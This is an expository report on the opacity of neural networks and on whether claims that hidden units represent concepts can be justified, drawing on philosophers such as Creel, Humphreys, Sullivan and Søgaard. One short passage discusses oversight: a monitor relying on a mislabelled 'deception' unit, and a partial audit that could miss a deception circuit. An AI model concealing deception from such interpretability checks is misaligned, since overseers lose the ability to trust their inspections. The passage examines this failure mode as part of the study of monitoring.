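# Opacity of machine learning models and claims about their internal representations

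## Internal representations and the claims made about them

A machine learning model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from fitting to data, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that somebody wrote. Most of the important models today are artificial neural networks, which are opaque, meaning that people cannot know what matters about how they work. Even someone who has every number in such a network usually cannot say why it labels one photograph "wolf" and another "husky".

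Researchers nevertheless make confident statements about what these networks represent internally. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, collects examples from the technical literature: edge detectors in the early layers of image networks, later units that respond to wheels or grass, a neuron for the sentiment of a text, and neurons in large language models connected to space and time. A representation claim is a statement that some part of a network encodes or stands for a particular thing. This report follows the philosopher Eamon Duede in asking what such claims mean and whether anyone has good reason to believe them. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, objected that the word "representation" conflates what a part of a model does with what it corresponds to in the world.

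### Units, layers and training

A neural network takes in numbers and gives out numbers. For a photograph the inputs are the brightness values of the pixels. For a school's records they might be each pupil's age and grades. Between input and output stand units, which researchers also call neurons, and each unit does one small sum. It multiplies every one of its inputs by a number (the weight for that input), adds up the products, adds a constant, and passes the total through a fixed function. One common function keeps a positive total as it is and replaces a negative total with zero. In symbols, a unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ computes

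h = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result, h, is the unit's activation for that input. When researchers say that the unit "fires", they mean only that h is above zero.

Units stand side by side in layers. The first layer works on the raw input, the second on the activations of the first, and so on up to the last layer, whose activations are the network's output. The layers in between are the hidden layers. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, write out a whole network of three layers that predicts the mathematics grades of pupils in Portuguese schools:

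m(x) = σ₃(W₃ σ₂(W₂ σ₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃)

Here x is the list of facts about one pupil, each W is the table of weights for one layer, each b is that layer's list of constants, and each σ is the fixed function. The formula is complete, and a person could work through a small case by hand. Networks for images and text differ mainly in how their units are connected and in their size. In a convolutional network, the classic design for images, each unit connects only to neighbouring units. The transformer, the design behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, adds a mechanism called attention, which brings in context from elsewhere in the text. Kieval (2026) points out in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* that even very small models by today's standards have tens of millions of adjustable numbers.

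A training algorithm sets a network's weights. It repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures how far each output is from the right answer, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. People choose the wiring, the data and the measure of error, but they don't set the weights themselves. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

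Ordinary training measures error only in a network's output. Two networks with identical outputs get identical scores whatever their hidden units do, so training does not directly reward a hidden unit for matching a human concept. Some common techniques even work against such a match. Dropout, for instance, switches off random units during training so that the finished network does not depend too heavily on any one of them. Hidden units may still come to match concepts, but researchers have to examine the trained network to find out.

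### Why researchers call activations representations

When a network processes a photograph, the activations of one hidden layer form a list of numbers that depends on the photograph. In a simple network, every later layer works from that list alone, so the list can fairly be thought of as the photograph in another, usually more convenient, form. In the standard picture, which Kieval describes, each input is a point in a space with many dimensions, and each layer moves the points. In a network that sorts cats from dogs, training may move them until all the cats lie on one side of a flat boundary and all the dogs on the other, so that the final layer only has to draw the boundary. Machine learning researchers call this "representation learning". *The physics of representation* (Poldrack, 2020) connects their use of the word to its use in neuroscience, where scientists speak of representations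 without much dispute, although philosophers of mind have argued about the notion for decades.

Several discoveries gave some support to the idea that networks have internal representations. Barez and colleagues trace these discoveries back to 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that a network could learn units that encoded interpretable features of concepts. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus visualized what the parts of AlexNet, an image classifier, respond to, and found that early layers respond to edges and deeper layers to more complicated patterns. Soon afterwards other researchers examined individual units in text networks and reported some that tracked quotation marks, brackets, line length and negation, though nobody had trained the networks to have such units.

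Freiesleben thinks much of the field accepts an invalid argument about concepts. The argument is that people rely on concepts to recognise objects and write grammatical sentences, and networks now do the same tasks, so networks must have developed the same concepts. It is invalid because a task can have more than one solution. Freiesleben's example is a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. It answered correctly as long as snow kept appearing with the same animal, and it needed no concept of either animal.

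It helps to use "internal representation" to mean a pattern of activations, whether or not anyone has shown that the pattern stands for something. The forum essay *What the hell is a representation anyway* uses two terms from philosophy, "vehicle" for the pattern and "content" for what it stands for. Anyone with access to the network can record the vehicle, but a claim about its content needs separate evidence.

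### One unit and a basketball

Here is a unit small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, "orange" and "round", each of which is 1 if the object has the property and 0 if it does not. Both weights are 1 and the constant is −1:

h = max(0, orange + round − 1)

| Object | orange | round | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| White volleyball | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Traffic cone | 1 | 0 | 0 |
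| Orange (the fruit) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose an investigator tests only the first three objects. The unit fires for the basketball and not for the other two, which is fully consistent with both "this unit encodes basketball" and "this unit encodes orange and round". Showing the same three objects a thousand more times would not distinguish the two claims. Showing an orange would, because the unit fires even though no basketball is present. But the investigator has to think of trying an orange, and nothing in the first three results indicates that a test is missing.

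Anyone who can read the formula can skip the experiment. It contains orange and round and nothing about rubber, bouncing or sport, so "basketball" was always too much to say. The formula is readable, though, only because somebody wrote "orange" and "round" beside the inputs. In a deep network the inputs to a hidden unit are the activations of other hidden units, and nobody has labelled those. What the investigator sees there is

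h = max(0, a + b − 1)

Every weight and every step of the calculation can be inspected, but they reveal very little about what h represents. If a and b could only be 0 or 1, the formula would at least show that h needs both. But activations usually take other values. With a = 2.5 and b = 0, the unit fires at 1.5, so a strong enough value of a can activate h without b, and h can't be read as "a and b together" either. Finding out what h responds to requires knowing what a and b respond to, which means going back another layer. This search ends at the first layer, whose inputs have labels, but the labels are of the type "brightness of the pixel in row 40, column 12" rather than "orange", and there may be millions of weights between those pixels and h.

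Freiesleben and colleagues show the same loss of meaning in the grades example. Their traditional statistical model predicts a pupil's mathematics grade (on a scale from 0 to 20) as 10.46 + 0.77x, where x is how far the pupil's grade in Portuguese lies above the average. Both numbers can be interpreted directly. A pupil who is average in Portuguese has a predicted mathematics grade of 10.46, and each extra point in Portuguese adds 0.77 to the prediction. The neural network predicts better, with a mean squared error on new pupils of 8.9 against 16.0, though it also uses many more facts about each pupil. Its inputs are still meaningful, but nobody can say what its individual weights mean. A high value for one weight may raise the predicted grade, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on the rest of the network.

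The forum essay *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* argues that the difficulty of working out what a model's internal elements refer to is not peculiar to neural networks. If the variable names are removed from a model built from logic or probabilities, working out from the structure alone what each variable refers to is, according to the essay, basically the same problem, and we are no better at solving it. This seems right as far as it goes, and the essay correctly locates the difficulty in the labels, but it leaves out how the labels got there. In traditional modelling, as Freiesleben and colleagues describe it, scientists pick each variable because it refers to something, and if they come across an element with no meaning, they either find one for it or discard it. The variable names record that work, which nobody has done for the hidden units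 of a neural network.

Real units can be much stranger than the basketball unit. Freiesleben and colleagues reproduce a case from Chris Olah's research group in which a single unit of an image network fires for cat heads, car bodies and bees. An investigator who tested it only on pets and furniture would have reported that it detects cats. Barez and colleagues therefore ask for more than a few matching examples before anyone says that a neuron in a language model corresponds to "blue". The activation should be large whenever the word is "blue" and close to zero otherwise, and raising or lowering it should move the model's output towards or away from things related to blue.

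### Claims about the model and claims about the world

That last requirement also depends on what the rest of the network does with h, which the table leaves out. If the basketball unit is part of a network that sorts pictures of sports equipment, and every later weight on h is zero, the unit still fires for orange, round things but has no effect on any output. It would then be false to say that the network relies on this unit to output "basketball". That is a model-directed claim, meaning a claim about what the model uses to reach its output. Someone who studies the network and concludes that colour and shape distinguish basketballs from other balls is making a world-directed claim. Such a claim treats the inside of the network as evidence about the target, the part of the world that the model is about.

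A claim about how a model classifies images can be true even when the corresponding claim about the world is false. The husky classifier uses snow in the image to tell huskies from wolves, although snow is not what distinguishes the animals. Discovering this teaches an engineer something useful about the classifier but teaches a zoologist nothing about wolves.

A classifier that recognizes wolves by the snow in the background would not mislead anyone about wolves, because people already know what wolves are. Users are easier to mislead when the model may have learned something they don't know. Suppose a network predicts a property of a chemical compound from its elements, and its developers announce that it has worked out by itself which elements resemble one another. If the claim is about how the network makes its predictions, it needs to be tested by experiments on the network. If a chemist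 takes it as a reason to search the network for chemistry that is not yet in the textbooks, those experiments are not enough, because a regularity inside the network could be a by-product of the data or the training.

Freiesleben and colleagues similarly distinguish two purposes, auditing a model and using it for scientific inference, and insist that they "must not be conflated". An auditor distrusts the model and can check it against known answers or legal standards, whereas a scientist who hopes to learn from the model has to trust it to some extent because the answers are not known. Freiesleben and colleagues want several rounds of audits before a model is used for scientific inference.

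Philosophers disagree about how much a model's opacity matters to scientists. Sullivan (2022) argues that people struggle to understand a phenomenon through a model mainly because they lack scientific evidence linking the two, rather than because the model is complex. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, is more optimistic, arguing that current networks often do contain internal models that track real regularities, though in terms that do not match those of the target. Kieval is doubtful. The usual tools for studying activations can show that a network uses some piece of information, but Kieval thinks they explain the network without necessarily giving anyone a representation of the target to reason with. Even if Freeborn is right, a chemist would not know from that alone which unit to examine or what to call it.

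A wrong world-directed claim can send a laboratory after a relationship that exists only in the training data. Model-directed claims matter more to people who oversee AI systems, because they want to know what a system is doing when its outputs look fine. If a monitor relied on a unit labelled "deception" that in fact responds to talk of secrets, it would flag a spy novel and miss a plain lie. Barez and colleagues worry most about false confidence. They give the hypothetical case of a team that examines 30 per cent of a model's computations and reports finding no circuit for deception (no set of connected parts that produces it). The report could be accurate even if the other 70 per cent contained such a circuit.

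## The forms of opacity

A model can be opaque to several people who would each need something different to understand it. The hypothetical team that examined 30 per cent of a model could examine the rest if it had the time. An outsider would first need the weights, which the company holds. A judge who obtained the weights would not know how to read them, and an expert with the weights and years to study them might still be unable to say what the model was doing.

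In *How the machine thinks*, Burrell (2016) distinguished three sources of opacity in systems such as spam filters and credit scores: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and the nature of machine learning itself. In the second case, the system is open to inspection but most people cannot follow the code or the mathematics. The third affects even experts with full access, because Burrell describes a mismatch between how models are trained and how people reason. Training adjusts an enormous number of quantities together to reduce an error (optimisation in a high-dimensional space), while people reason about a few things at a time and expect each to mean something.

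A system can be secret without being complicated. US courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) cites it as a model that is opaque because it is proprietary, although its documentation indicates that it is not too complex to understand. If it were published, anyone who knows some statistics could presumably understand it. Publishing the weights of a large neural network would also end the secrecy, but the mismatch would remain.

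### Algorithm, code and run

Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, sets aside secrecy and lack of training and asks what can still be opaque to skilled people with full access. She distinguishes three kinds of transparency and defines opacity as the lack of any of them. Functional (or algorithmic) transparency is knowledge of the algorithm a program carries out, meaning the high-level rules that turn any given input into an output. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm, which takes more than being able to read the code. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on one occasion, with particular hardware and data.

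Many of Creel's examples come from scientific software that involves no machine learning. Climate models accumulate "kludges", local fixes that make the program work but have no basis in theory, and after enough of them scientists may no longer know what algorithm the whole model follows. Cosmologists knew what calculation the software packages CLASS and CAMB were both supposed to perform, but they discovered errors in the code only when they compared the results. In a telescope carried by a high-altitude balloon, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics and corrupt the data. Studying the algorithm or the code would not reveal this fault, because it occurs only when the program runs.

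"The algorithm" of a trained network can mean at least two things. The learning algorithm is written by people, and Duede and Davey (2024) point out in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* that students in a first machine learning class often have to write their own version of it. The learned algorithm is whatever procedure the finished weights carry out, and in general nobody can state it. For example, the formula for the three-layer network that predicts mathematics grades specifies every multiplication, but it doesn't explain what procedure the multiplications carry out together.

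Creel gives two reasons why it isn't enough for an expert to follow the calculation through. Doing so may take longer than a human lifetime, and tracing one input explains only one path through the program. Someone who had worked through every multiplication for a photograph of a husky might still not know what the network would do with the next photograph, or how much any one unit had contributed.

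Creel also holds that each form of transparency can occur without the other two. This is hard to accept for structural transparency, because knowing how code carries out an algorithm seems to require knowing which algorithm it is. Duede and Davey conclude that trained networks are opaque at the level of the algorithm and therefore at the level of structure too. But it is possible to know the algorithm without knowing how the code carries it out. The cosmologists, for example, knew the algorithm but were wrong about the code.

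### Opaque to whom

Facchini and Termine describe a "received view" among researchers who try to make AI systems explainable, which holds that opacity is an intrinsic property of a system and a by-product of its complexity. The philosopher Paul Humphreys, who introduced the idea of epistemic opacity in his work on computer simulations, instead defined it relative to an agent. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) quotes his definition of the essential form. A process is essentially epistemically opaque relative to an agent X at a time t if and only if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all of the "epistemically relevant elements" of the process.

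A weaker definition, which Creel quotes, requires only that an agent does not know all the epistemically relevant elements of a process at a given time. A program can be opaque in this sense to a student who has not yet read its code, and reading the code can remove the opacity. A process is essentially opaque to an agent if the agent's nature makes it impossible to know all of these elements, even with unlimited study.

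Both definitions depend on what counts as relevant, and philosophers disagree about that. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, note that some count only the steps of the computation, while others include the choices that went into the model, such as its parameter settings. Because the definitions refer to "all" relevant elements, a process is essentially opaque to a person who cannot know even one of them, including a person who knows exactly what one unit does. A network's essential opacity therefore does not show that a claim about one of its units is unfounded. Whether it makes such claims harder to check is also disputed.

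Humphreys later described representational opacity, a form specific to systems like deep neural networks. Ratti reports that it covers both how a network builds its model of the data and the content of that model. Humphreys characterises the network's representations as implicit and distributed. People can identify the content of an implicit representation only by some inference or transformation, and for networks they often do not know which one to use. A distributed representation spreads each feature over many units, and each unit helps represent many features. Traditional scientific models are mostly local, meaning that each element of the model represents one element of the target.

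Two invented units are enough to show the difficulty. Suppose that each cat in a picture adds 2 to the activation of unit u₁ and 1 to that of unit u₂, and that each car adds 1 to u₁ and 2 to u₂. Both units respond to both things, and a reading of 2 on u₁ could mean one cat or two cars. The number of cats is nevertheless there to be found:

cats = (2u₁ − u₂) / 3

For one cat this gives (4 − 1)/3 = 1, and for two cars it gives (4 − 4)/3 = 0. The formula counts cats exactly, but a researcher without it sees only two numbers that change with the cats and cars present. In a real layer with thousands of units, a researcher would not know which combination to try, or whether the layer represents "cat" at all.

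Better methods might therefore remove some representational opacity, but essential opacity cannot be remedied, by definition. Humphreys and a co-author left open whether some of the representations are permanently unknowable. Ratti adds that how much harm opacity does depends on what the network is used for. In cancer genomics, biologists may be unable to turn a network's internal relations into a mechanism of disease, but the same network can sort tumours into molecular types, which biologists can compare with clinical and laboratory measurements. Such comparisons help with sorting tumours but not with working out what the network represents.

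### What a network learned and how it learned it

Boge (2022) distinguishes opacity about what a deep network has learned from opacity about how it learned it, meaning how the network changes its function in response to data. Søgaard (2024) makes a similar distinction in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*. A network is inference-opaque when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives output y for input x. It is training-opaque when they cannot say how, in general, its parameters came from the training data. A doctor can likewise explain a diagnosis by referring to the case at hand ("this patch on the X-ray looks like a tumour") or to past experience ("your symptoms are identical to those of past patients who had cancer").

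Søgaard then looks for the causes of opacity by taking a small model that everyone agrees is transparent, adding one typical property of deep networks, and considering whether the model becomes opaque. One such model is Naive Bayes, a classifier that combines many probabilities, each of which comes from a simple count in the training data. With a million probabilities, nobody can follow why it reached a given decision, so size is enough for inference-opacity. But each probability is still easy to explain from the data, so the classifier is not training-opaque. The reverse is true of a network with only two weights. People can see what it does, but its final weights may depend on the order of thousands of training examples, and usually nobody records that order.

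Søgaard finds by the same test that neither continuous values nor nonlinear functions are enough to make a model opaque. Nor, he finds, is hidden units' lack of defined meaning, which matters more for claims about representations. He argues that a hidden unit that combines two inputs is no more mysterious than the use of mass as shorthand for volume times density. He also proposes, as a bold hypothesis, that no small model is inference-opaque.

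This may be right about predictions, but a person without the concept of mass could follow every prediction of such a network and never realise that the hidden unit computes mass. Søgaard's definition covers explaining an output but not identifying what a unit stands for. Boge's opacity about what was learned seems closer to the second problem. Boge regards this opacity as unique to deep networks. Søgaard doubts that, because several other learning methods are also large, have many parameters without fixed meanings, and are sensitive to the order of the data.

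Stein and Raidl take up the question of how networks learn. By learning opacity they mean a lack of understanding of how the weights change over the course of training and of the phenomena that result, such as how fast the error falls. This does not contradict Duede and Davey's remark that the training procedure is transparent. A person can know the rule for updating the weights and have little idea where it will lead. In simplified form the rule is

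new wᵢ = wᵢ − ε · gᵢ

Here wᵢ is one weight, ε is a small number that sets the step size, and gᵢ is the slope of the error with respect to that weight. Stein and Raidl point to a feedback loop in this rule, because gᵢ depends on all the current weights and every update changes the slopes for the next one. Even a network with two weights has this loop. If its output is w₁w₂x and it is trained on a single example in which x is 1 and the right answer is 1, the squared error is (w₁w₂ − 1)². The slope with respect to w₁ is 2(w₁w₂ − 1)w₂, so the update to w₁ depends on w₂. For networks with billions of weights, researchers have no tractable theory of the fine detail and have to generalise from experiments.

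They trace learning opacity to two other features of training. One is sensitivity to the strategy for choosing the initial weights. Programmers draw these weights at random from a probability distribution, and in an experiment by Kaiming He and colleagues, a change in one parameter of that distribution determined whether a network learned its task or failed to converge. The other is sensitivity to the training data, including their order. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang imperceptibly altered a single training image, and the resulting network reversed its predictions on 16 of 30 test images.

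Stein and Raidl conclude that learning opacity comes from neither lack of access nor human cognitive limits, and that some of it may be impossible to remove, because a network without the properties that cause it would learn in a fundamentally different way. Their claim about cognitive limits goes too far. Much of their case rests on experts being unable to foresee, without doing the calculation, what a given starting strategy or data set will lead to. This inability is a fact about experts as much as about networks, which fits well with Humphreys's view that opacity is relative to an agent.

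### The link between model and target

Even if someone overcame all of this and could explain every step inside a network, the lack of evidence linking the model to its target might remain. Sullivan calls this link uncertainty and considers it the main obstacle. She rejects the usual assumption, as *Digging deeper with deep learning?* describes it, that scientists can understand a target through a model only if they understand the model.

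One of her examples is Deep Patient, a network that turns a patient's medical records into a general description that doctors can use to predict later illness. Even if doctors could read this description perfectly and found that it relied on how often a patient had blood tests, they would still have to study patients to learn whether the frequency of testing reflected the disease or the hospital's habits.

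A model can be fully readable and still have the same problem. Creel mentions Ray Fair's 1978 model of elections, in which a strong economy outweighs everything else and returns the governing party to power. The correlation is fairly robust, but political scientists did not accept it as a satisfying theory without an account of the processes behind it, so Creel calls the model opaque. Sullivan's diagnosis seems to fit better, because the model itself is clear but evidence about voters is missing.

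Boge objects that Sullivan does not go far enough. In his view, the opacity of deep networks and their role as mere instruments of prediction can combine to leave scientists with discoveries they cannot explain. Both positions are compatible with the practical point that link uncertainty is harder to reduce when nobody can say what a network has learned, because researchers have to know what they are looking for in the world before they can gather evidence for a link.

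Sullivan (2022), in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, distinguishes external opacity, which concerns whether the model is valid for its target, from internal opacity, which concerns the inferences the model makes. She thinks people should demand more validation and more transparency when the consequences of a mistaken conclusion would be worse.

### Four cases

Suppose a school uses the simple regression for mathematics grades, 10.46 + 0.77x, and keeps it secret. A parent who knows that the formula is a straight line and can submit made-up pupils needs only two to work it out. A pupil with x = 0 gets 10.46 and a pupil with x = 1 gets 11.23, so the intercept is 10.46 and the slope is the difference, 0.77. A parent who can't submit pupils has to wait for the school to publish the formula. Once it is published, anyone can check the claim that the model relies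 on grades in Portuguese by reading the formula, and there are no hidden units to misread. Some run opacity can remain after publication, because the formula doesn't show how the school collected its data. Creel's example is a risk score that uses a person's number of past arrests. If the police arrest one racial group more often for the same crimes, the score is skewed in a way that the formula doesn't reveal.

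Anyone can download the trained weights of a large open-weight model, though its developer may still keep the training data secret. Duede and Davey describe such weights as available to inspect but not surveyable. At one weight per second, a person would need more than 300 years to read ten billion of them, and would still not know the learned algorithm. Making the model smaller helps only partly. Søgaard reports that researchers can remove 19 out of every 20 weights from some networks with little loss of performance, but that still leaves 50,000 weights out of a million. He compares simplified versions of a network to summaries of a long novel, which become easier to take in as they leave more out. A large open-weight model therefore still has functional, structural and representational opacity, along with opacity about how it learned.

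A network can also come from a known program, with no training. Søgaard gives a small decision tree that outputs 1 for red cylinders and blue boxes and 0 for red boxes and blue cylinders. Let r be 1 for red and 0 for blue, and let c be 1 for a cylinder and 0 for a box. Someone can then compile the tree into a network by hand:

h₁ = max(0, r + c)

h₂ = max(0, r + c − 1)

output = 1 − h₁ + 2h₂

For a red cylinder, h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 1, so the output is 1. For a red box, h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0, so the output is 0. The person who chose the weights knows that h₁ counts how many of the two properties are present and that h₂ fires only when both are. The network has no learning opacity because its weights were chosen by hand. A stranger who received a much larger network of this kind, without the program or the labels, might find it as opaque as a trained one, even though the stranger and the designer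 would have the same weights.

A very large network compiled from a known program casts some doubt on Søgaard's claim that size alone is enough for inference-opacity, because the network could still be clear to its author. The computer program that Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used in 1977 to help prove that four colours suffice for any map is a similar case. It checked 1,834 graphs and ran for more than a month. No human can survey the result step by step, yet Duede and Davey stress that Appel and Haken could say at any moment what the program was doing and why. Søgaard's definition escapes the counterexample only because it concerns what experts can say on inspecting the network, and the network's author also has the program. Size prevents understanding when people have no shorter description to work from, and trained networks come without one.

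In the last case, two networks have the same architecture, data and training code but different random starting weights. No one has hidden anything, and a team could save every intermediate step of both runs, but the networks may still differ internally. The two-weight network above gives the correct output whenever w₁ times w₂ equals 1. If training starts at w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0.1 and takes small steps, it ends near w₁ = 2.06 and w₂ = 0.49. Swapping the starting values swaps the final ones. The two trained networks give the same outputs, but a statement about the size of the first weight is true of only one of them.

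In larger networks, the numbering of the units is also arbitrary. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 possible orderings, all of which leave the network's outputs unchanged if the connections move with the units. Søgaard also notes that different training examples will influence the two networks, because which examples cause errors depends on the network's current state. A claim about unit 212 therefore applies to only one trained network. To say that networks of this design learn to detect wheels, a researcher has to examine several of them and have a way to match their units. A complete record of both runs would let the team replay the training, but it would not by itself explain why the runs diverged.

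The forms overlap, and one network can be opaque in most of these ways at once. The table separates them by remedy. "Better methods" means new ways of analysing a network that people can already access.

| Form of opacity | What is hidden | From whom | What would remove it | Representation claims it obstructs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy (Burrell) | Weights, code or data | Outsiders | Access | Outsiders cannot test any claim about a particular unit or layer |
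| Technical illiteracy (Burrell) | The meaning of code and mathematics that are open to inspection | People without the training | Training | None for experts; other people have to take the claims on trust |
| Functional opacity (Creel); inference-opacity (Søgaard) | The procedure that leads from input to output | Everyone, including the developers | Better methods, at least in part | "The network recognises wolves by doing this" |
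| Structural opacity (Creel) | How the parts together carry out the procedure | Everyone, unless someone built the network from a known program | Better methods, at least in part | "This unit performs this step" |
| Run opacity (Creel) | What the hardware and data did on one occasion | Anyone without records of the run and the data | Access | "This activation reflects the photograph", when it may reflect a fault |
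| Essential epistemic opacity (Humphreys) | At least one relevant element of the process | A given agent at a given time | Nothing, for that agent at that time | Claims that require knowledge of the whole process |
| Representational opacity (Humphreys); opacity about what was learned (Boge) | What a pattern of activations stands for, if anything | Everyone, until someone finds the right transformation | Better methods; for some patterns perhaps nothing | "This unit encodes cats" |
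| Learning opacity (Stein and Raidl); training-opacity (Søgaard) | Why training produced these weights | Everyone, including the developers | Better methods in part; perhaps nothing for the rest | "Networks of this design learn to detect wheels" |
| Link uncertainty (Sullivan) | Whether a pattern in the model holds in the target | Anyone who studies the target | Evidence about the target | World-directed claims, such as "these elements resemble one another because the network groups them" |

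## What it can mean for a model to represent something

Two researchers can have full access to the same network, agree about every measurement and still disagree about whether one of its units represents cats. One may mean that the unit's activation rises when there is a cat in the picture, while the other may mean that the rest of the network uses the unit to recognise cats. Better methods of analysis won't end the disagreement unless the researchers say what they mean by "represents".

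### What a part does and what it corresponds to

Duede traces much of the confusion to two senses of "representation". In the functional sense, an internal state is a representation because of its effect on what the system does. In the relational sense, a part of a model is a representation because it corresponds to some aspect of the target. Activations that later layers use to compute a label are a representation in the functional sense, whatever they correspond to. The height of the mercury in a thermometer corresponds to the temperature, so it is a representation in the relational sense even if the thermometer controls nothing and nobody reads it.

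A state can therefore be a representation in one sense but not the other. If a network's predictions about chemical compounds become much less accurate when researchers remove one layer, the network evidently depends on that layer, but the layer might correspond only to a habit of the laboratories that supplied the data.

Duede also places models on a scale according to how many of their parts correspond to something in the target. In a fine-grained model, most parts do. The school's regression, 10.46 + 0.77x, is fine-grained because each number corresponds to a fact about pupils' grades. Kieval explains that linear models stay interpretable, even with too many terms for anyone to take in, because they add up separate contributions. If the other inputs stay fixed, raising one input always moves the prediction in the same direction. A single hidden layer can remove this property. In the hand-built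 network for coloured shapes, whose output is 1 − h₁ + 2h₂, the effect of changing blue to red depends on the shape: it lowers the output from 1 to 0 for a box and raises it from 0 to 1 for a cylinder.

Highly idealised models are at the other end of the scale, and most of their parts have no such meaning. Duede's example is the lattice gas, a model of fluids in which identical particles move along a regular grid, one step at a time, and follow simple rules when they collide. Water has no grid, and no particle in the model stands for a particular molecule. But the average movement of a great many particles resembles the flow of a real fluid, so the model as a whole represents the fluid even though its parts do not represent parts of the fluid.

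In 2023 Duede concluded that deep learning models represent their targets in the relational sense, but are best understood as highly idealised. The abstract of a 2025 revision no longer describes them as highly idealised. Duede now holds that "in general, we have no good reason to believe" that these models contain "locally semantically decomposable" representations, meaning stable parts that each stand for some part of the target. On either version, a chemist may be right that a network represents something about compounds and still have no grounds for saying that unit 212 represents electric charge. But the revised conclusion is about the evidence, so a researcher could overturn it for a particular network by finding such parts.

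Sullivan's *Do ML models represent their targets?* compares machine learning models in science to highly idealised toy models. Scientists learn from toy models even though these barely resemble their targets, and Sullivan argues that the strategies that explain this can also explain how scientists learn from machine learning. Kieval objects that scientists who use a toy model divide it into parts and say what each part stands for, whereas people who apply a general-purpose network usually just read off its predictions.

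How much this objection matters depends on one's view of scientific representation. On substantive views, a model represents its target because of an objective relation between them, such as similarity, which people help to establish by interpreting the model. Kieval argues that general-purpose networks fail this condition because nobody has interpreted them in the required way. On deflationary views, a model represents its target if people can justify the conclusions about the target that they draw from it. This condition is easier for networks to meet, but representation would become an almost trivial notion if every accurate prediction counted as such a conclusion.

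Kieval proposes that a network can represent its target when knowledge of the target shaped its design. For instance, a chemist might build a network whose predictions cannot change when a molecule is rotated. This would give the network's structure some meaning, but it would not determine what any hidden unit stands for. Duede, Sullivan and Kieval disagree about whether a whole network represents its target, and none of their accounts gives a reason to think that a single unit represents a particular concept.

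### Information, usability and use

Most representation claims concern a state inside a network, and for these a more detailed scheme is available. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, reviewed how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word, and sorted their uses into three levels. If r is an internal state and x is the thing that r supposedly represents, the central condition at each level is roughly this:

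| Level | Condition |
|---|---|
| 1. Information | r depends statistically on x, so that learning r changes the probability of x |
| 2. Usability | a simple function recovers x from r |
| 3. Use | changing r changes the output as a change in x would |

Level 1 is so permissive that a person's heart rate represents excitement and green leaves represent past sunlight. Baker and colleagues require only that the dependence is not spurious. Computer scientists often work at this level because it lets them compare the mathematical properties of representations without first arguing about whether they count as representations. But information alone cannot explain what the layers of a network are for, because processing a signal cannot add information to it. The pixels of a photograph therefore carry at least as much information about whether it shows a cat as any later layer does, and at Level 1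 they already represent the cat.

Level 2 explains what the layers add, which is a better format. The signal that leaves the retina contains the information that a person needs to identify an object, but only a complicated calculation can extract it. Later stages of the visual system rearrange the signal until a weighted sum is enough. The same thing can happen with two units. Let u₁ and u₂ each be 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally common, and let x be 1 when the two units differ and 0 when they match. Neither unit alone is any guide to x. No weighted sum with a cut-off gets more than three of the four combinations right. Yet one further layer is enough to make x explicit:

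x = max(0, u₁ − u₂) + max(0, u₂ − u₁)

Whether a format is usable depends on who or what has to read it. Baker and colleagues compare the retina to an encrypted file, which arguably represents its contents only for someone with the key. A person's brain can decode that person's own retina, so the retina may represent objects only for that person. By convention, researchers usually count information as usable if a linear function can extract it, although real units can do more than a linear function in some ways and less in others.

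Baker and colleagues also include usefulness at Level 2, meaning that x matters to the system's goals. Wall texture is useless to a rat that only has to find its way through a maze, even if a scientist can easily decode the texture from the rat's brain. The texture becomes useful if the rat can escape by climbing. Two scientists can therefore disagree about what the brain represents simply because they describe the rat's task differently.

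A state can pass at Level 2 and make no difference to anything. In the earlier example of two units that respond to both cats and cars, the number of cats is (2u₁ − u₂)/3. Suppose that the network has only one output, which counts cars:

output = (2u₂ − u₁) / 3

Adding a cat to the picture raises u₁ by 2 and u₂ by 1, so the output changes by (2·1 − 2)/3, which is zero. Anyone who knows the right weighted sum of the two units can compute the number of cats, but the network doesn't use that number. Both units are still essential, because removing either one would make the output wrong. Showing that a network uses a unit therefore doesn't show that it uses everything a researcher can read from that unit.

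Level 3 requires a state to have the right kind of effect. Baker and colleagues describe a task in which a viewer watches moving dots and judges their overall direction. Many parts of the nervous system carry information about the direction of some dots, but at Level 3 only the states that contribute to the judgement represent it. The effect need not reach outward behaviour, because working memory may store a fact that never becomes relevant and a researcher can still say that the memory system uses it. An effect on behaviour is also not sufficient, because a stroke may change how an animal catches its prey by some means other than changing what a state represents. Researchers must show that an intervention changes the output in the way that a change in x would, which is much harder than showing that it has some effect.

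A state can represent something at one level without doing so at the levels below. An animal that plans a route it has never taken may have a state that represents the route at Level 2, although the state carries no information about the animal's present surroundings. Object identity in the retina's signal fails at Level 2 if the reader has to be linear, but it seems to pass at Level 3, because a viewer would say "dog" if someone could replace the signal that a cat produces with the signal that a dog produces.

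### Being able to get it wrong

Many philosophers also require that a state which represents x be able to misrepresent x. A map meets this requirement because it can show a river in the wrong place, but a footprint does not, because any mistake about who left it is made by the person interpreting it.

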